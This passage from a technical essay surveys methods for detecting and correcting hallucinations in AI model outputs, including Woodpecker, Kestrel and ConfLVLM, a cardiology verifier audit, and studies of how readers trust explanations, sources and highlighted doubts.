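Some of the lost recall may not be damage. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, relabelled the 500 images in the usual version of the test. Of the official "yes" answers, they found 9.3% wrong and another 13.8% ambiguous. In one image, a scooter is labelled as a motorcycle, and some parsley is labelled as broccoli. A detector that confirmed every clearly present object and no others would have a recall of 76.9% on the official labels. Grounding DINO's recall of 79% therefore does not prove that it overlooks a fifth of real objects, though its misses may not be the mislabelled or ambiguous cases.

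### Correcting newer models

Newer models score higher on POPE without correction than any model in the Woodpecker paper did with it. *SpecLook* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model, scores 92.1%, 89.1% and 87.6% in the random, popular and adversarial settings. The best corrected scores in the Woodpecker paper were 87.67%, 84.33% and 83.00%. The two papers used different samples of questions, but the gap is four to five points in every setting.

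The larger Qwen3-VL-8B also finds more of the objects. *SAVAA* (2026) reports its recall in the random setting as 91.37%, averaged over three image collections. A pipeline that replaced the model's answers with those of a detector with 79% recall would lose many real objects.

In a more direct test, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Kestrel*, applied Woodpecker to Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, replacing every component except the visual verification module with Qwen3-VL. On POPE questions about MSCOCO images, accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. InternVL3.5 went from 90.77% to 91.20% in the random setting, so 88% is not a strict ceiling. Perhaps a stronger corrector sometimes keeps a right answer when the detector is wrong, but the experiment did not isolate this effect.

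The MME results were worse. Qwen3-VL scored 731.66 out of 800 both before and after correction. The paper lists a gain of 10 points for Woodpecker, but the subtask scores do not support it. InternVL3.5 fell from 743.33 to 715.01 because it lost points on counting, position and colour. Woodpecker lowered its counting score by eight points, whereas in 2023 it had raised every model's counting score by at least 58.

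Newer models may still need checking on harder tasks. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B has an accuracy of 88.84% on POPE but only 58.14% on questions that falsely presuppose something about the image. A verifier that can't improve a model's already high accuracy on one task could still help on a harder one, provided that the verifier can handle the harder task.

### An audit of a medical verifier

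Yes/no tests have a known answer to every question, but for free text, researchers often treat the verifier's flags as correct, so they cannot see its mistakes. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, checked the flags by hand.

Their pipeline used GPT-5.4 to answer 160 questions about four European heart guidelines from memory. GPT-4.1-mini divided each answer into claims, compared each general medical claim with five retrieved passages, and flagged any claim the passages appeared to contradict. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the flagged claims, for up to three rounds. The researchers ran every question three times with each of four ways of dividing and filtering the guideline text, which produced 1,920 final answers.

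The first round of checking produced 606 flags:

| Finding | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| The verifier was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| The claim was correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| The claim followed a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Fewer than half of the flags identified a real hallucination, although the verifier rarely flagged a correct claim. It accepted 14,274 claims, most of them correct, so the 235 correct claims it flagged by mistake were less than 2% of all correct claims. Because correct claims were so common, even this low rate produced almost as many false alarms as real detections.

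Flags were somewhat more reliable when all four retrieval setups agreed, but even then they were often wrong. The 606 flags covered 160 distinct claims. Of the claims flagged under all four setups, 56.4% were real hallucinations, compared with 26.0% of those flagged under only one.

Using GPT-5.4 as a second check was useful but far from decisive. It confirmed 234 of the 284 correct flags, but also 113 of the 235 mistaken ones. Requiring both models to flag an error would have raised the share of correct flags from 47% to 61%, but the pipeline would have missed 50 of the 284 real errors.

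False flags led the pipeline to damage correct claims when it rewrote answers. It fully corrected 38 of the 59 distinct hallucinations it found, but it also introduced errors into 15 of the 75 correct claims it had flagged by mistake. That is about two new errors for every five it fixed. It weakened other correct claims. The final answers contained 49 flagged claims that were genuine errors, and correction had introduced 17 of them.

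Masimov and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the pipeline reduced hallucinated content roughly tenfold, from 284 false claims to 32 answers with an error. This comparison mixes claims with answers. The number of false claims fell from 284 to 49, or about sixfold, which is still a large improvement.

Both figures leave out the errors that the verifier accepted. An internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found five errors. One was a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that about 452 accepted claims (3.2%) were wrong, with a plausible range of 95 to 963. The verifier may therefore have missed more errors than it caught.

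The verifier was also inconsistent: a single run flagged only 36% to 41% of the 59 known hallucinations, while three runs together flagged 71% to 80%. Repeated runs cost only a few cents per question, but they would presumably add false flags too. One internist made all the clinical judgements, and another doctor might have judged some cases differently.

### Better verifiers

Supporters of correction can reply that these failures are specific to particular verifiers. In *BiVerify*, an older method called ProgCo fixed 9.4% of the wrong answers and spoiled 3.7% of the right ones. BiVerify fixed more than four times as many while spoiling hardly any more. It fixes more answers than it spoils when a model's error rate is above 9%, compared with 28% for ProgCo, so it could help much stronger models.

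Mao and colleagues' system, Kestrel, is a similar example for images. It replaces Woodpecker's detector with SAM3, a newer model that outlines each object, and gives its judge enlarged views of the objects as well as written evidence about their number, colour and position. Kestrel raised Qwen3-VL's MME score from 731.66 to 760.00 and InternVL3.5's from 743.33 to 763.34. Woodpecker had either failed to improve these scores or lowered them. On POPE, Kestrel improved the two models by about three percentage points on average.

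The gains are fairly small for the extra time Kestrel takes. It took 18.75 seconds per question on average, compared with 0.78 for Qwen3-VL alone. A developer with that much time could instead run a larger model, which the experiment did not test.

Adding a second verifier helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Ding and Zhang give a formula for the best accuracy that any rule could achieve by choosing between two models' answers:

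best possible accuracy = 1 − e₁e₂ − φσ₁σ₂

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates, each σ is the square root of e(1 − e), and φ is the correlation between the models' errors. If each model is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are uncorrelated, at least one of them is right on 96% of questions. If the correlation is 0.5, the figure drops to 88%. Correlated errors probably explain part of the cardiology result, since the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, made all four sets of flags.

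SpecLook applies this idea by giving its models different views of an image. A small model answers from the whole image, chooses a region to enlarge and answers again, while a larger model sees only the whole image. Showing the larger model the enlarged region as well made it more accurate by itself, but the combined answers became less accurate because the two models made more of the same mistakes.

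The second look is also a useful check by itself. Of 10,791 questions, only 681 (about 6%) received the same confident answer on both looks, but all 681 answers were right.

### Smaller edits and abstention

Small edits protect the rest of the text, but they do not prevent the worst kind of miscorrection, because changing "yes" to "no" or deleting the mention of a helmet that is really there is also a small edit. In the cardiology study, GPT-5.4 had instructions to fix the flagged problems and keep everything else, but it still made correct claims wrong because the flags were wrong.

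Kestrel limits edits by the strength of the evidence rather than by the length of the edit. Its judge can find a claim supported, contradicted or without sufficient evidence, and the system changes an answer only if the judge is highly confident and cites evidence. Otherwise it keeps the answer and gathers more evidence. This rule improved accuracy much less than the outside visual evidence did. On the MSCOCO questions, removing the rule lowered accuracy from 89.45% to 89.30%, a difference of about 14 answers in 9,000, while removing the visual evidence lowered it to 87.58%, barely above the uncorrected model's 87.37%.

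A system can also abstain by removing doubtful claims instead of correcting them. ConfLVLM, proposed in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, scores how well each claim fits the image and deletes those below a threshold. Its developers set the threshold using 400 images with labelled claims. For each image, they found the lowest threshold that would have removed every error, then chose a single threshold high enough to do this for about 90% of the images. If new images are similar, at least 90% of their descriptions should contain no errors.

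The method can also weight errors by severity, counting an invented object as three points and any other error as one. A developer who allows two points per description would then accept two wrong colours but no invented objects. The method's developers chose these weights based on a common view that invented objects do more harm. The guarantee also depends on the labels, which came from GPT-4o.

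When set to allow no errors, ConfLVLM reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that contained an error from 87.8% to 10.2%, but its reported F1 score implies that about two-thirds of the claims it deleted were true. For GPT-4o-mini, which made fewer errors to begin with, that share was about 95%, or roughly 19 true claims deleted for every false one. As with the break-even point, filtering can do more harm when the model is better.

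In one example, LLaVA-1.5 described a bathroom with a bathtub, a toilet, a sink, a mirror and a plant. Strict filtering removed every claim except that the bathroom's atmosphere appeared "clean and well-maintained". The method also counts an empty answer as free of errors.

A less destructive option is to keep doubtful claims and send them to a person. Masimov and colleagues recommend this when two verifiers disagree. GPT-5.4 disputed 11 of 300 claims that the first verifier had accepted. The internist found that three of those 11 were wrong, compared with two of 89 undisputed claims. At those rates, reviewing fewer than 4% of the accepted claims would find about a third of the missed errors. The numbers are small, and the method works only if the reviewer can recognize the error.

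## Which errors are left for the reader, and who can use each method

Even a pipeline that corrects more claims than it makes wrong leaves some errors in the text. Woodpecker's detector may remove the obvious errors and leave the subtle ones in a description that now looks checked.

Removing the obvious errors does no harm by itself. Suppose a batch of descriptions has ten obvious errors, of which readers miss 10%, and ten elusive ones, of which they miss 70%, so they miss eight in total. If correction removes eight of the obvious errors and two of the elusive ones, readers miss about six, although the share they miss rises from 40% to 58%. Correction backfires only if people also read less carefully. If they missed 50% of the remaining obvious errors and 90% of the remaining elusive ones, they would miss 8.2, slightly more than before.

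Some of the remaining errors are easy to spot. In an example from Patil and colleagues, LLaVA's output placed a car to the left of a fire hydrant when it was to the right. The Woodpecker-style system did not correct this, though most people with the photograph would see the mistake.

A direct test of whether correction makes readers careless would give people descriptions with and without correction and count the errors they miss. The tests of Woodpecker and RelCheck did not do this. Pang and colleagues measured how often people caught a model's remaining errors, but the model had been trained with DAPO-V and its output was not corrected by a verifier. The evidence therefore has to come from experiments on related questions.

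### What a box confirms

Yin and colleagues would reply that Woodpecker's boxes make the corrected text easier to check. This is plausible for the car and the hydrant, since two boxes drawn on the photograph would show at once which object is on the left. But Woodpecker prints each box as four decimals, so an interface would have to draw the boxes.

A box also confirms less than it may seem to. In the sentence "The boat is made of wood", a box after "boat" shows where the boat is but gives no evidence that it is wooden. A reader who finds the boat and moves on hasn't checked what it is made of. A citation can mislead in the same way if the source covers the subject of a sentence but not the number in it.

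RelCheck's list of edits is more specific because it gives the evidence for each edit, with a confidence level of high or medium. However, the list covers only what the system changed, so it omits any error the system wrongly accepted.

### Explanations and sources

Two experiments with text models show how people use such evidence. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge 20 difficult claims each. One group saw only the claim. A second also saw ten Wikipedia passages, a third saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, and a fourth saw both the passages and the explanation, with citations linking them. A fifth saw two explanations, one arguing for the claim and one against it.

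In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three working links, both, or neither.

The table shows the percentage of people's final answers that were right. In Si and colleagues' study, "model right" and "model wrong" refer to ChatGPT's verdict on the claim. People in the first and third rows did not see that verdict.

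| Shown with the claim or answer | Si, model right | Si, model wrong | Kim, model right | Kim, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 61 | 49 | 67.2 | 21.8 |
| Explanation | 87 | 35 | 78.2 | 17.2 |
| Sources | 79 | 54 | 73.4 | 31.8 |
| Both | 87 | 43 | 79.9 | 23.1 |

In both experiments, explanations helped when the model was right and hurt when it was wrong. Sources alone worked best against the model's errors. Adding sources to an explanation recovered eight points in the first experiment, which was not statistically significant with 16 people per group, and six in the second. The results are more alike than the conclusions drawn from them. Si and colleagues see no benefit in combining the two, while Kim and colleagues recommend sources as a promising way to reduce misplaced trust.

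Sources probably helped so little because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. Part of that gap may be because careful people click more. Some participants also wrote that just having links made an answer seem more credible, which is the effect that critics of correction should worry about. A box drawn on the picture needs no click, so readers might use it more than a link.

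People took about 2.5 minutes to check a claim with the passages and one minute with the explanation, and their overall accuracy was almost the same (73% and 74%). The paired arguments for and against raised accuracy to 56% where ChatGPT's single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where that explanation was right. Since ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims, the pairs lowered accuracy overall.

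The best display depends on how accurate the model is. According to Kim and colleagues' figures, people answer more accurately with sources and an explanation than with sources alone once the model is right more than about 57% of the time. If the model were right 95% of the time and people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would be right on 77% of questions with sources and an explanation, and 71% with sources alone. But the explanation would also lead them to accept more of the model's errors. A developer who counts all errors alike would include the explanation, while one who worries mainly about undetected errors might leave it out.

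### Contradictions as warnings

Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the contradictory wrong answers and 83.3% of the consistent ones. Only three questions produced contradictions, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. But Si and colleagues also found that when people judged a claim correctly despite a wrong explanation, the most common reason they gave was that the explanation contradicted itself.

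When RARR, a post-hoc correction method, corrected the number of Homer Simpson's fingers but not the conclusion that depended on it, the mismatch gave the reader a reason to check. A more thorough corrector would have made the two claims agree. That is an improvement if the verifier was right, but if it was wrong, the text is now consistently false and the reader no longer has a mismatch to notice.

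### Confidence without better judgement

Polished text can raise readers' confidence without helping them judge whether it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read explanations from three language models and estimated the chance that each answer was right. With ordinary explanations, people rated a random right answer above a random wrong one only about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 75% to 78% for the models' internal probabilities. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

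Wording that admitted doubt was more useful. Explanations that opened with "I am not sure" rightly lowered people's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in this subset. But their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but usually did not know the right one.

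### HILL: marking doubtful text

If readers respond to signs of doubt, a system could mark suspect passages and leave the text alone. *HILL* (Leiser, Knaeble and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, built on ChatGPT. After each answer, it sends four more requests to the same model: for sources, for signs of paid content or political slant, for factual errors and subjective statements, and for an accuracy score from 0 to 100. The user sees the original answer with suspect passages highlighted, and can open the explanations and links. Before showing the links, HILL removes any that don't work, which in early trials was about half of them.

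Leiser and colleagues tested HILL on 128 questions. It flagged 24 of the 38 wrong answers and 28 of the 90 right ones. The flags were useful but far from reliable, since 46% of flagged answers were wrong, compared with 18% of unflagged answers and 30% of all answers.

Its overall confidence score barely distinguished right answers, which averaged 83.8, from wrong ones, which averaged 82.4. Yet many of the five users interviewed considered the score the most important feature. Half of it comes from the rating the model gives its own answer, which may be much less informative than the internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues used.

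False alarms do less damage here than in a pipeline that rewrites answers. Each of the 28 mistaken flags takes up some of the reader's time, but a corrector might have changed some of those right answers to wrong ones, as happened in the cardiology study.

But marking can create false security. In a survey, 17 people rated how critically they viewed statements presented as fact, and the average was 5.12 out of 7 with plain ChatGPT and 3.76 with HILL. Leiser and colleagues warn that HILL may make people more likely to trust the errors it misses. The survey asked for opinions and did not measure how many errors people caught, so it only suggests that people trust text more when it looks checked.

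### Readers who cannot check, or do not

Whether an error is "obvious" or "elusive" depends on the readers and their situation. Pang and colleagues set the 15-second limit in their first dataset to capture quick, intuitive judgements. People given a minute would presumably find some of the elusive errors. But more time would not necessarily help with the claim about the wooden boat, since most people accepted it almost at once.

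Expertise probably matters as much as time. Pang and colleagues recruited people from fields such as mathematics, design and computer science to keep any single field from dominating, so the labels fit a general reader. Steyvers and colleagues' participants mostly lacked specialist knowledge of the topics, and they made the answers slightly worse when they overrode the model on multiple-choice questions. They were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. A specialist might do much better and would find different errors elusive.

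An organization could collect labels from its own readers. For example, an insurer could ask its claims staff to judge photographs of boats, then use their answers to compute steering directions or training weights. The 4,470 responses in the first dataset took at most about 19 hours of people's time, because each had a 15-second limit. Preparing the statements and checking which were true would take longer.

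The harm formula includes the chance that a reader misses an error. For a blind reader, that chance is high for almost every visual error, so only frequency and severity distinguish one error from another. Boxes don't help blind readers either. This is the strongest case for correcting everything a verifier can reliably check, including errors a sighted reader would have noticed.

The same applies when a program files descriptions or acts on them without anyone reading them. The program can at least use the coordinates, for example by sending the marked region to a second detector.

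### What each method requires

The table compares what a developer needs for the main methods.

| Method | Access to the original model | Human labels | Extra work per answer | Evidence a reader can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker and RelCheck | Finished answer only | None | Several model calls | Boxes (Woodpecker), list of edits with reasons (RelCheck) |
| HILL | Finished answer only | None | Four more requests | Marked passages, explanations, links |
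| Verifier-Guided Decoding | Attention values, control over word choice | Existing labels of objects in images | About 60% more time | None |
| Steering by verifiability | Internal states | 4,470 responses from 40 people | No extra calls | None |
| DAPO-V | Weights, for retraining | Five judgements per source item, from 65 people | None after training | None |

A customer of a closed model can use only the methods in the first two rows, and these take extra time. Wu, Zhang and Song (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Neglect*, put post-hoc pipelines at three to five model calls per answer, made one after another. Woodpecker can exceed this on a detailed description, because its five stages use GPT-3.5-turbo three times and three other models. Patil and colleagues needed about 1.5 hours to run 240 short questions through the uncorrected model, the Woodpecker-style system and RelCheck, or about 22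 seconds per question for all three. At that speed, an insurer could process a day's photographs overnight, but a chatbot user would notice the delay.

The pipelines also differ in what data they send to OpenAI. Woodpecker sends only text, and a developer can run its two image models locally. RelCheck sends the image as well, which could rule it out for medical photographs.

Someone who controls the model can steer it with little compute, and does not always need new human judgements. Wu and colleagues derive their directions within minutes from small sets of examples in which the image conflicts with common sense or with the text. But they found that steering towards the image made false objects more common in some models, so a developer has to test which way to steer each one. Their method also does not distinguish errors that people notice from errors that people miss.

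### Which methods work together

Post-hoc correction can follow any of the other methods. A developer could train a model with DAPO-V, steer it while it runs, correct its answers with a verifier and mark whatever remains doubtful. Leiser and colleagues describe marking and correcting as complementary.

The developer would have to train the model first, though, and then compute steering directions or fit an attention-based verifier, because training changes the model's internal states. Each improvement also makes it harder for an external verifier at the end to break even.

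Some methods may interfere with each other when combined. Steering made Qwen2.5-VL-3B answer "Uncertain" more often. If it also made a model hedge more in its descriptions, Woodpecker would check fewer of the model's claims. That might be acceptable for readers who take the hedge as a warning, but less so for a program that ignores it.

Verifiability could also determine what a system does with a claim after a verifier flags it. For text, Si and colleagues similarly suggest showing people the explanation when it is probably right and the raw passages when it is probably wrong. For images, a system could mark a flagged claim that readers can easily check by looking, such as a car's position, and let them decide. It could correct or remove a claim about a boat's material, or send it to a specialist, because marking it would do little to help readers who cannot tell wood from fibreglass. To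 do this, the system would have to predict how hard each new claim is for its readers to check.
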